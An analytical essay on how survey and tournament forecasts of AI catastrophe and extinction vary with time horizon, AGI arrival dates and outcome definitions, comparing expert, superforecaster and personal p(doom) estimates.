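A series of medians looks like one person's opinion, but the middle respondent for 2030 may not be the middle respondent for 2100. In this invented example, three experts produce exactly the medians of the 2026 panel:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | **0.3%** | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Second expert | 0.01% | **2%** | 20% |
| Third expert | 2% | 4% | **5%** |
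| Median | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

None of the three experts expects a nearly constant hazard, though the medians suggest one. The first thinks most of the danger will pass by 2030. The second sees hardly any danger before 2030 and a great deal after 2050. The third expects the yearly hazard to fall by about 95% between the first period and the last.

A group's median can rise for later dates even if almost nobody in the group raises their answer. Suppose that, in a group of 101 people, 50 answer 0.1% for every date, another 50 answer 10% for every date, and one person answers 0.3% for the earliest date and 5% for the latest. The median then rises from 0.3% to 5%. Real groups are not split this neatly, but a steep rise in the median still doesn't show how many members took the horizon into account.

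The institute has published the tournament's raw data, so anyone can count how many participants gave the same probability for 2030 and 2100, and how many gave a lower one for 2100. At least a few participants seem to have made the mistake of giving a lower probability for a later date. One participant recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050, and hoped that the organisers had filtered them out. His complaint was about the tournament in general, so it doesn't show that anyone did this on the AI questions.

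Superforecasters' estimates of AI extinction ranged over more orders of magnitude for 2030 than for 2100. If everyone had repeated their 2030 answer for 2100, or multiplied it by the same factor, both ranges would have spanned the same number of orders of magnitude. The range narrowed, so people with the lowest answers for 2030 must generally have raised them by the largest factors. One would expect this from forecasters who were almost sure that AI could not end humanity in eight years but much less sure about 78.

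A few people with very high answers for every date would make the mean rise much less steeply than the median. An answer of 20% for 2030 can grow at most fivefold for later dates, while an answer of 0.0001% can grow by a factor of thousands. In the first stage of the tournament, the highest superforecaster answer for extinction by 2030 was 21.9%. One answer of that size among 88 would by itself bring the mean to about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the group's final median.

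### Bets that nobody can collect

The available market-like forecasts of AI risk are of limited use here. Hadshar compares the tournament with two forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. They put the chance that an AI failure would reduce the human population by more than 10% at 3.99%, and by more than 95% at 1.9%. Both forecasts are for 2100, so they can't be used to measure how the probability grows with the horizon. A market might be a better source than a survey because traders who neglect the horizon would lose money to those who don't, but Metaculus users compete for accuracy scores and reputation, not money.

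If a real-money market did offer several dates, its prices would have to rise with the horizon. Suppose a share that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 costs six cents, and a share for 2050 costs four. A trader could sell the first, buy the second and keep two cents. If the catastrophe came by 2030, the dollar from the 2050 share would cover the dollar owed on the 2030 share. If it came after 2030 but by 2050, the trader would gain another dollar. A few people making this trade would correct the prices even if all the other traders had ignored the dates, so rising prices would show only that some traders had compared them.

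The prices would not necessarily rise by the right amount. If a share for 2100 cost five cents when the true chance was 2%, a trader could bet against the catastrophe by paying 95 cents now for a dollar in 2100. The trader would gain about 5% over 74 years, or 0.07% a year. Almost any savings account pays more, so few people would bother to correct the price. The same mistake in a share for next month would be worth correcting, so errors are likely to grow with the horizon.

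Market prices can't measure the probability of extinction. A share that pays if humanity dies out is worthless, because nobody would be left to collect the money. Even someone certain that AI would end humanity by 2100 would have no reason to buy one. Betting against extinction is safe for the same reason, since the loser would never have to pay. The price should therefore be close to zero for 2030, 2050 and 2100 alike. The terms of the bet would explain these flat prices, which an observer might mistake for scope insensitivity.

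Tournaments that reward accuracy have a similar weakness. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes ordinary tournaments as poorly suited to existential risk, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. If organisers will pay forecasters only if humanity survives, forecasters score best by giving extinction a probability of zero. In practice this incentive is small, because lowering an answer from 0.1% to zero improves a Brier score by one millionth if extinction does not occur.

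In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 99.99% probability that there would be no AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, the first of the tournament's dates, and the AI experts gave 99.65%. If none occurs by then, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003, which will do very little to settle which group's forecasts were better.

This is why the tournament used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. The organisers rewarded the closest predictions, which they could do within months. The participants who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar notes some evidence that this skill is associated with accuracy on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds for forecasts decades ahead.

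Reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that everyone shares. If a whole group gave the same probability for 2050 and 2100, the member who predicted exactly those answers would score best.

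## Whether risk numbers follow the respondents' own dates for advanced AI

If only very advanced AI is dangerous, the probability of catastrophe by a given date should rise in step with the probability that such AI has arrived by then. Testing for this is stricter than testing whether risk estimates rise with later dates, because it compares respondents' risk estimates with their own beliefs about timing.

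### Arrival and risk in the 2026 panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming the panel does agree, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance that it happens by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065.

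Multiplying these figures by 80% gives an arrival probability of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. Arrival by 2050 is therefore half as likely as arrival by 2100. A few weeks later, the experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, so the 2050 figure was 40% of the 2100 figure.

The experts' 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030 also fits the arrival dates fairly well. If the 20% chance of arrival by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is about 7%. About 4% of arrivals by then would end in catastrophe, compared with 5% by 2050 and 6% by 2100.

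A short delay between the arrival of advanced AI and catastrophe could explain why the risk figures lag slightly. With a five-year delay, the 2050 risk figure would depend on arrivals by 2045, and the 2100 figure on arrivals by 2095. Linear interpolation between the experts' dates gives a 31% chance of arrival by 2045 and 77% by 2095, which lowers the ratio to 0.4.

But this agreement is only suggestive, because it combines medians from different questions as if one person held them all. In this invented example, three experts produce the panel's medians:

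| | AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if before 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Second expert | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Third expert | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 16% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40% by 2050, but the median expert in this group puts the probability at 16%. The catastrophe figures also use another median, from a later survey that some panelists may have skipped.

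The experts' figures are also close to what a constant yearly hazard unrelated to AGI would produce. Under such a hazard, the 2050 probability would be about a third of the 2100 probability, while the experts' arrival dates imply half. The experts' actual ratio is 0.4. A 2100 median of 4% instead of 5% would have matched the arrival dates exactly, and 6% would have matched a constant hazard, so rounding alone could account for either difference.

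Superforecasters fit the arrival view less well. Their median probability of AGI before 2100 was also 80%, with 2047 as the median year, so their probability of AGI by 2050 should be more than half of their probability for 2100. Their probability of catastrophe by 2050 was only 0.37 times their probability of catastrophe by 2100.

Forecasters may also expect dangers that don't require AGI. According to insider.gr, the panelists' scenarios for mass death included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, and an AI that turns on humanity. One participant wrote that the most plausible routes would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Some of these scenarios could happen before most panelists agree that AGI exists, and any of them might still happen afterward.

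### A sharper test from 2022

The 2022 tournament is a better test because its participants thought AGI was very unlikely by 2030. The organisers asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The table gives the median probabilities, then how often AGI's arrival would have to end in catastrophe to produce each group's catastrophe figures.

| Median answer, 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
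|---|---|---|---|
| AGI affirmed, superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Catastrophes per arrival, superforecasters | 1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| AGI affirmed, AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Catastrophes per arrival, AI experts | 4% | 11% | 14% |

The superforecasters' probability that advanced AI will have arrived is 75 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and their probability of catastrophe is 213 times as high. Their arrival dates therefore explain most, but not all, of the growth in their risk figures.

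The rest could come from a delay between arrival and catastrophe, which would affect the 2030 figure most, or from noise. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters and five AI experts answered the arrival question, far fewer than gave the forecasts behind the catastrophe medians. An answer of 0.02% instead of 0.01% for 2030 would have doubled the first ratio in the table.

The superforecasters' probabilities of extinction follow their probabilities of advanced AI arriving much less closely. Their median for extinction is about 1/10,000 of their median for arrival by 2030, 1/700 by 2050 and 1/200 by 2100. The ratio could rise because they expect a long delay between arrival and extinction, or because they believe later AI will be deadlier.

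### Forecasts that assume advanced AI arrives

Asking people to assume a particular arrival date tests more directly whether their risk figures depend on it. When the 2022 superforecasters assumed AGI or transformative AI by 2070, their probability of AI extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled.

That factor also indicates how much of the total risk comes from arrivals by 2070. If the chance of such an arrival is p, and the risk given that arrival is m times the overall risk, those cases account for p × m of the total. In a follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an economic transformation of similar size. With m at 4, arrivals by 2070 account for 52% of the extinction risk by 2100. The rest would have to come from arrivals between 2070 and 2100, or from AI that falls short of this definition.

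However, the result depends heavily on how advanced AI is defined. The same superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance to transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year when world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. At that probability, a fourfold increase in risk accounts for only 15% of the total risk. This calculation combines group medians and may not hold for any one person, but the answers do show that superforecasters connected the danger with the arrival of advanced AI.

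The 2026 panel made a similar assumption for all three dates. The Forecasting Research Institute described a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| AI catastrophe, experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
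| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid progress compared with no assumption | 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |

insider.gr summarizes the effect of rapid progress as a rough doubling for both experts and superforecasters. For experts, that is accurate for 2100, but the increase is larger for earlier dates. This is the pattern one would expect if the danger depends on arrival. Many of the arrivals that the rapid scenario moves to 2030 would have happened before 2100 anyway, so the scenario adds more to the near-term risk than to the long-term risk.

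The figures for the rapid scenario are harder to reconcile with a danger that comes only when advanced AI arrives. The scenario assumes that extremely capable AI exists by 2030, but the experts place only one of their ten percentage points of risk before the end of that year. They place another four between 2031 and 2050 and five after 2050, at least 20 years after AI matched the best humans. These figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year from 2031 to 2050 and 0.1% a year from then until 2100.

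Experts could reasonably give such answers if they expect AI to make pathogens or wars more dangerous for decades, or if they think an AI takeover would take a long time. But the numbers might also come from people who assumed the scenario, chose a figure for one date and then adjusted it for the others because the layout prompted them to.

Rapid progress may also make advanced AI more dangerous when it arrives. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. If so, advanced AI is more dangerous the earlier it arrives, and the probability of catastrophe should grow more slowly with the horizon than the probability of arrival. In the panel's figures without an assumption, the probability of catastrophe instead grows faster between 2050 and 2100, so any such effect must be weaker than whatever shifts their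 risk toward later dates.

### The dates depend on the question

Comparing respondents' risk estimates with their arrival dates for advanced AI works only if those dates are reliable, and small changes in wording can move them by decades. In the 2023 researcher survey, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents for the probability of HLMI for set years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely.

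(For HLMI, the set years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Most other milestones had 50 in place of 40. An earlier round had introduced the difference by mistake, and the team kept it so that the rounds would be comparable.)

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2057 when asked for its probability by set years, but by 2040 when asked for the year it would reach set probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Asking about set years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

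Grace and colleagues don't know which wording gives more accurate answers. The wordings may produce different answers because people are too cautious with whichever number they have to supply. They would then seem to expect HLMI late when asked for probabilities, because they keep those low, and early when asked for years, because they keep those close to the present. This would resemble the partial adjustment Mellers found when she varied the time period that forecasting questions covered.

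The choice of wording also changes how much the risk should grow between 2050 and 2100. If the yearly chance of HLMI arriving is constant and the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2057, HLMI has a 42% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 79% chance by 2100. The risk by 2050 should then be about half the risk by 2100. If the cumulative chance reaches 50% in 2040 instead, the chances are 67% and 96%, and the risk by 2050 should be 70% of the risk by 2100.

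Risk questions usually name a year and ask for a probability, so the fairest comparison is with arrival questions that do the same. The panel's arrival question named one year, 2100, but then asked for dates. If it had directly asked for the probability of AGI by 2050, the answer might well have been below 40%, which would have brought the experts' arrival and risk figures closer together.

The gap is even larger when researchers are asked about jobs instead of tasks. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 survey, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, but gave the automation of all occupations a 50% chance only by 2098, 56 years later. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and 104 years in 2022. Yet HLMI already covers every task, and jobs consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why any occupation would take another half-century to automate.

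*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 2023 gap as a framing effect. But it describes HLMI as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person. The survey's definition was much more demanding, so this description would make the gap look less strange than it is.

Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they note other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, although the question was only about when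 machines could do the work.

The dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for the automation of all occupations imply very different answers to the extinction questions. The 2023 survey gave the automation of all occupations a 50% chance by 2116. If the danger began only then, and full automation does eventually happen, the chance of it happening within 100 years would be only slightly more than half. An all-time mean of 16.2% should then come with a 100-year mean of about 8.5%. The actual 100-year mean was 14.4%, and the difference is far too large to be explained by chance. The HLMI date of 2047 is early enough to make 14.4% plausible. Respondents either connected the danger with something closer to HLMI or paid little attention to the 100-year limit.

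Some respondents may have been thinking of AI still more powerful than HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If the danger starts only with this more powerful AI, much of the risk comes decades after HLMI. Most of it would still fall within the century, but the probability of catastrophe by 2050 would be much lower.

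### When the expected date moves closer

Progress in AI gives forecasters reason to expect advanced systems sooner. The next table shows how this should change their risk figures, using the combined HLMI forecasts from 2022 and 2023, which gave a 50% chance of arrival by 2060 and 2047 respectively. It assumes a 10% chance that catastrophe soon follows arrival, and a constant yearly chance of arrival from the end of 2023.

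| Probability of catastrophe | 50% chance of arrival by 2060 | 50% chance of arrival by 2047 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1.2% | 1.8% | about 50% |
| By 2050 | 4.0% | 5.4% | about 35% |
| By 2100 | 7.6% | 8.9% | about 17% |
| Ever | 10% | 10% | none |

If respondents expect advanced AI sooner, their probability of catastrophe by 2030 rises most in relative terms. Their all-time probability doesn't change, because advanced AI still arrives in the same scenarios, only earlier. It would rise if they also thought that a quicker arrival was more dangerous.

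AI researchers' answers to the undated extinction question barely changed between 2022 and 2023, while their expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. The mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. This matches the prediction in the table, but the 2022 group was small, so the 95% interval for the change in the mean runs from about −3.3 to 4.3 percentage points. Respondents who ignored time altogether would also have given the same answer in both years. Asking for probabilities by 2030 or 2050 would have distinguished the two explanations.

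In the same surveys, respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. If respondents had come to see HLMI as about a third less dangerous, and extinction risk depends on HLMI, their all-time extinction probability should also have fallen by about a third, to around 10%. It didn't fall, and the 95% interval excludes a drop that large. The two stable means may therefore not reflect stable beliefs about HLMI's arrival and danger.

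Superforecasters answered questions about both AI risk and the timing of AGI in 2022 and 2026, so changes in the two can be compared. Their probability of catastrophe by 2030 rose tenfold while their probability for 2100 barely changed, roughly as one would expect if they thought AGI would arrive sooner. Their figures for 2050 fit less well. Their median probability of AGI by 2050 was 20.5% in 2022, and their 2026 answers imply at least 40%. If they had considered catastrophe equally likely given AGI by 2050 in both years, their 2050 risk figure should have risen from 0.73% to at least 1.4%, but it rose only to 0.88%.

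Respondents may have come to see the arrival of AGI as less dangerous, or to expect a longer delay between its arrival and any catastrophe. The comparison is also rough because the two groups had different members and answered different questions about AGI.

### What a single date leaves open

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, surveyed attendees ahead of the event. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. These respondents are far from a random sample of AI experts, since people who work on existential risk usually do so because they consider it high.

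The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. With AGI expected by 2033, a horizon of 2100 includes almost seven decades after arrival. A probability for 2100 can't show whether respondents expect the danger in the 2030s or much later. The question also covered extinction and disempowerment from any cause, but even if all of the risk came from AI, the same 25% could mean very different things:

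| When the danger comes | By the end of 2033 | From 2034 to 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after AGI arrives | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Spread over the century at a constant hazard | 3% | 22% |
| About 30 years after AGI arrives | close to 0% | about 25% |

The first row assumes that AGI is almost certain to arrive before 2100. Its hazard until 2033 is about 1.7% a year, more than four times that in the second row. Someone deciding which protections to build first would need to know which of the two scenarios the respondents had in mind.

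Respondents who expected AGI earlier tended to give higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and, with 59 respondents, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Differences in the time left between AGI and 2100 can explain little of the correlation, because the years by which respondents thought AGI was 50% likely ranged from 2027 to 2045, and even the latest leaves more than 50 years.

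The 2023 researcher survey had a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Their median probability of extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe. If HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, an 11-year difference in expected arrival should hardly affect an all-time probability.

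People who expect AGI soon may think there is too little time to make it safe, which would justify a higher probability even for a distant horizon. Or they may be more impressed by AI, and so give both earlier dates and higher risks. Asking the summit's attendees about 2035 as well as 2100 would have shown how much of their 25% risk they expected to fall in the first years after AGI.

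## Horizons beyond 2100 and estimates with no date

People who disagree sharply about AI risk by 2100 may still agree about the long run. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 with 22 people who held opposing views. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

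The sceptical and concerned groups both estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. After weeks of reading and argument, the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

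### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes between 2023 and 3023. The set included extinction from AI, whether through misuse, accident or the AI's own intent. It also included AI cutting the population to less than half its 2023 level, or pushing well-being in the median country below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. (The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.)

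As before, the yearly hazards assume evenly spread risk within each period and treat each group's medians as one person's answers.

| At least one bad outcome | Concerned, median | Concerned, yearly hazard | Sceptics, median | Sceptics, yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 0.56% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 0.05% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 0.002% | 20% | 0.03% |
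| None by 3023 | 60% | | 70% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the "none" figures from 100% and conclude that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years and the sceptics 30%. Adding up the three periods gives 39% and 39.6% instead. The totals can differ because medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole. On either calculation, the groups are much closer over a thousand years than for 2100.

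Timing explains much of this. The concerned group put most of its risk before 2100, so its total hardly grows afterward, while the sceptics' total keeps rising for centuries. Both groups gave a high probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with medians of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

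The sceptics expected a long delay because some important tasks might still require people, robots might lag behind software, and companies and governments might adopt AI slowly or decide against it. One sceptic said their view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century". Another thought that people would probably build AI capable of creating extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years.

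The sceptics' estimates still grew more slowly than a constant annual risk would imply. If the risk stayed at the 0.10% a year implied by their median for this century, the probability by 3023 would be 64%, about twice the 30% they gave. They may expect humanity to learn to live with AI, or they may have adjusted too little for the extra 900 years, as the ordinary forecasters in Mellers's experiments did over much shorter periods.

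The way Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups also makes the long-run agreement look more impressive than it is. They recruited people for their disagreement about existential catastrophe by 2100, so almost any other question was likely to show a smaller gap. With 11 people on each side, one or two different recruits could also have moved the medians considerably.

### How much the definition matters

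The thousand-year question differs from the original in both outcome and horizon. In a reply to a reader, the Forecasting Research Institute gives medians for an intermediate outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. These medians help separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the horizon.

| Outcome and horizon | Concerned | Sceptics | Concerned figure divided by sceptics' | Gap in percentage points |
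|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 |
| More than 60% of humanity dies, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Wider set of bad outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Measured as a ratio, the disagreement narrows mostly because of the wider definition, which cuts the ratio from 167 to 4.6 with the date held at 2100. The extra 923 years then cut it to 1.3. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon reduces it. A reader who regards 0.12% and 7.6% as very different will therefore attribute most of the narrowing to the definition, while one who regards both as small will attribute it to the horizon.

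The two groups also had different disasters in mind. The sceptics' median probabilities by 2100 were 4% for very low well-being through deliberate misuse of AI, 2.5% for unintended very low well-being, and 1% for the loss of half the population. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction totalled about 0.06%, compared with 15.5% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about extinction alone over the thousand years, so the groups may agree that AI will eventually do serious harm but disagree about whether it will kill everyone.

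Definitions can also leave out outcomes that some people fear most. One reader of the institute's summary objected that AI could take control of the world while keeping the economy growing and many humans alive. He thought the project's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he would count as one. By his estimate, a broader definition would roughly quadruple the probability without changing the date. The sceptics' probability for the wider set of outcomes also rose about fourfold, but with a change in the horizon from 77 years to a thousand.

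A milder event can be more likely within a few years than a severe one is within a century. In the 2026 forecasting panel, the experts' medians imply about a 16% chance of the smaller kind of AI disaster by 2031 and a 5% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use a looser definition than the panel's. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, not necessarily by killing them, and humanity can recover. One of their examples is automation causing mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies. Someone who gives that a 10% chance by 2030 could be less worried about extinction than someone who gives a 1% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100.

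### Safety researchers asked about 50 years and about all time

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked the same participants for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI over two horizons, the next 50 years and any time. They sent the survey in August 2020 to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied.

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
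|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| At any time | 23% | 10% |

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett defined the event broadly, as either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They counted any such case that better development, deployment or governance of AI could have prevented. A war that became an existential catastrophe only because of AI would qualify.

Limiting the horizon to 50 years roughly halved the mean and median estimates of the safety researchers surveyed by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. Among the AI researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, a 100-year limit lowered the mean by only about a ninth. Both results could be explained if about half of the total risk fell in the first 50 years, over a third in the next 50 and the rest later. But the surveys also differed in other ways. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's respondents saw both horizons, while each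 of AI Impacts' respondents saw only one. The safety researchers had also spent far more time on the subject than a typical author of machine-learning papers.

Their all-time figure still implies that the danger will fade. A 12% chance within 50 years amounts to about 0.26% a year. At that rate, the probability would reach the all-time figure of 23% after about 102 years, so the rest of the future would have to be free of risk. The averages don't show how many respondents believed something close to this.

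The sample has an obvious bias, since people who consider AI harmless rarely take jobs in AI safety. General surveys of AI researchers have the same problem, though it is less visible. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that the least speculative people may think the subject is silly and not respond. This kind of selection affects the probabilities themselves more than the comparison between the two horizons.

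But the choice of respondents can matter more than the horizon. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports another survey of people who work on long-term AI questions, also with no time limit. It covered only cases in which AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended, which excludes deliberate misuse. This narrower scope should have made the answers lower than in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey, but the mean was about 40% and the median 30%.

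Part of the difference probably comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are unusually pessimistic about AI. They made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in this survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other. The answer format may also have contributed. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of probabilities, with fourteen choices below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The other survey asked for a number without offering a list. The means for these two undated questions, put to overlapping groups, differed by 17 points, while extending the horizon from 50 years to all time changed the mean by 11 points.

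### Personal estimates

People often state or quote individual p(doom) figures without a time horizon. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is widely quoted as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as putting it at effectively zero. The missing date matters much more for the 99% figure, because a risk that is effectively zero over a long period is also effectively zero over any shorter one. A constant risk of 0.1% a year reaches 99% after about 4,600 years if nothing else ends humanity first, so an undated 99% is compatible with a fairly low risk this century.

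Even people who know about the problem tend to compare the numbers. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* set its findings beside ten other estimates and mentioned the horizon for only two of them. The commenter said that the comparison would mostly ignore such differences and that readers should treat it very cautiously.

The two estimates with a horizon were Toby Ord's and Joe Carlsmith's, and the 2022 tournament also gave both to its participants as background. Ord's estimate, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, was 10% for the next hundred years. The commenter notes that Ord saw a substantial chance of advanced AI arriving only after that period, so his all-time figure could be noticeably higher. Carlsmith's estimate, from a 2021 report, was 5% by 2070 and covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity.

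More recent estimates tend to use shorter periods. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. In the September 2026 statement that insider.gr reported, the head of an Anthropic safety team gave a probability of more than 10% for the next decade.

| Estimate | Stated probability | Horizon | Yearly hazard | Same hazard for 100 years |
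|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 100 years | 0.11% | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | By 2070 | 0.10% | 10% |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10% to 20% | 30 years | 0.35% to 0.74% | 30% to 52% |
| Anthropic researcher, 2026 | More than 10% | 10 years | More than 1% | More than 65% |

Ord's estimate is twice Carlsmith's, but the two imply almost the same yearly risk because Carlsmith's period is about half as long. Ord and the Anthropic researcher both give 10%, but the researcher's estimate implies ten times the yearly risk. Ord's 10% over 100 years is 1 − 0.9^(1/100), or 0.105% a year, and the researcher's 10% over 10 years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or 1.05% a year.

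The last column puts the estimates on one scale, but none of these people has endorsed it. Anyone who thinks the danger will peak when advanced AI arrives would reject its assumption of a constant hazard. The estimates also cover different events. Ord's existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive with no prospect of recovery, while Hinton and the Anthropic researcher were talking about everyone dying. Adjusting for that would widen the gap between them and Ord, because their estimates are for a more severe event over a shorter time.

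Carlsmith estimated the risk by multiplying six probabilities. The date enters through the first, a 65% chance that people will be able to build the relevant AI systems at an affordable cost by 2070. The other five concern whether people would have strong incentives to build such systems and whether the systems would then seek power, succeed, and cause a catastrophe. If the first probability rose to 95% for a much later date and the others stayed the same, the result would rise from about 5% to 7.5%. Readers can make this adjustment because Carlsmith published each probability, but they can't do the same for most personal estimates, which are given as a single number.

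### The same 10% for a shorter period

Ord's 10% covered a century, the lower end of Hinton's range covered 30 years, and the Anthropic researcher's figure covered a decade. These estimates come from different people, so they don't show that anyone has changed their mind. But if one person kept saying "10%" while the period shrank from 30 years to ten, the yearly hazard implied by their estimate would triple, from 0.35% to 1.05%.

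A person who says "10%" may be grading the danger, meaning that it is serious but that humanity will probably survive. If so, they would give the same number for any period. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project talked about their numbers this way. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of most people dying, since both were far too high.

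But giving the same probability for a shorter period can also be correct. Suppose someone is confident in 2024 that advanced AI will arrive within 30 years, and thinks its arrival has a 10% chance of soon ending in extinction. Two years of rapid progress then convince them that it will arrive within ten. They should say 10% for 30 years in 2024 and 10% for ten years in 2026, because the arrival falls inside the horizon both times. Many forecasters did move their dates for advanced AI earlier in these years, so the period could realistically have shrunk in this way while the probability stayed the same.

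People also change their estimates when the date stays the same. Carlsmith reported in 2022 that his figure for 2070 had gone from about 5% to more than 10%. The period had barely changed, so he must have come to think the danger was greater. In the 2023 project, six concerned participants lowered their figures for 2100, and three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Such changes show that people revise their estimates in response to evidence about AI, but not that the same people would revise them for a different period.

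Asking the person again for a probability over the old horizon would help distinguish the explanations. Someone who believes the yearly hazard has tripled and will stay at that level should now give 27% for 30 years. Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated around an earlier arrival should give only slightly more than 10% and be able to explain why the later years are safer. Someone who gives 10% for both periods and has no view about the later years has probably not considered them.

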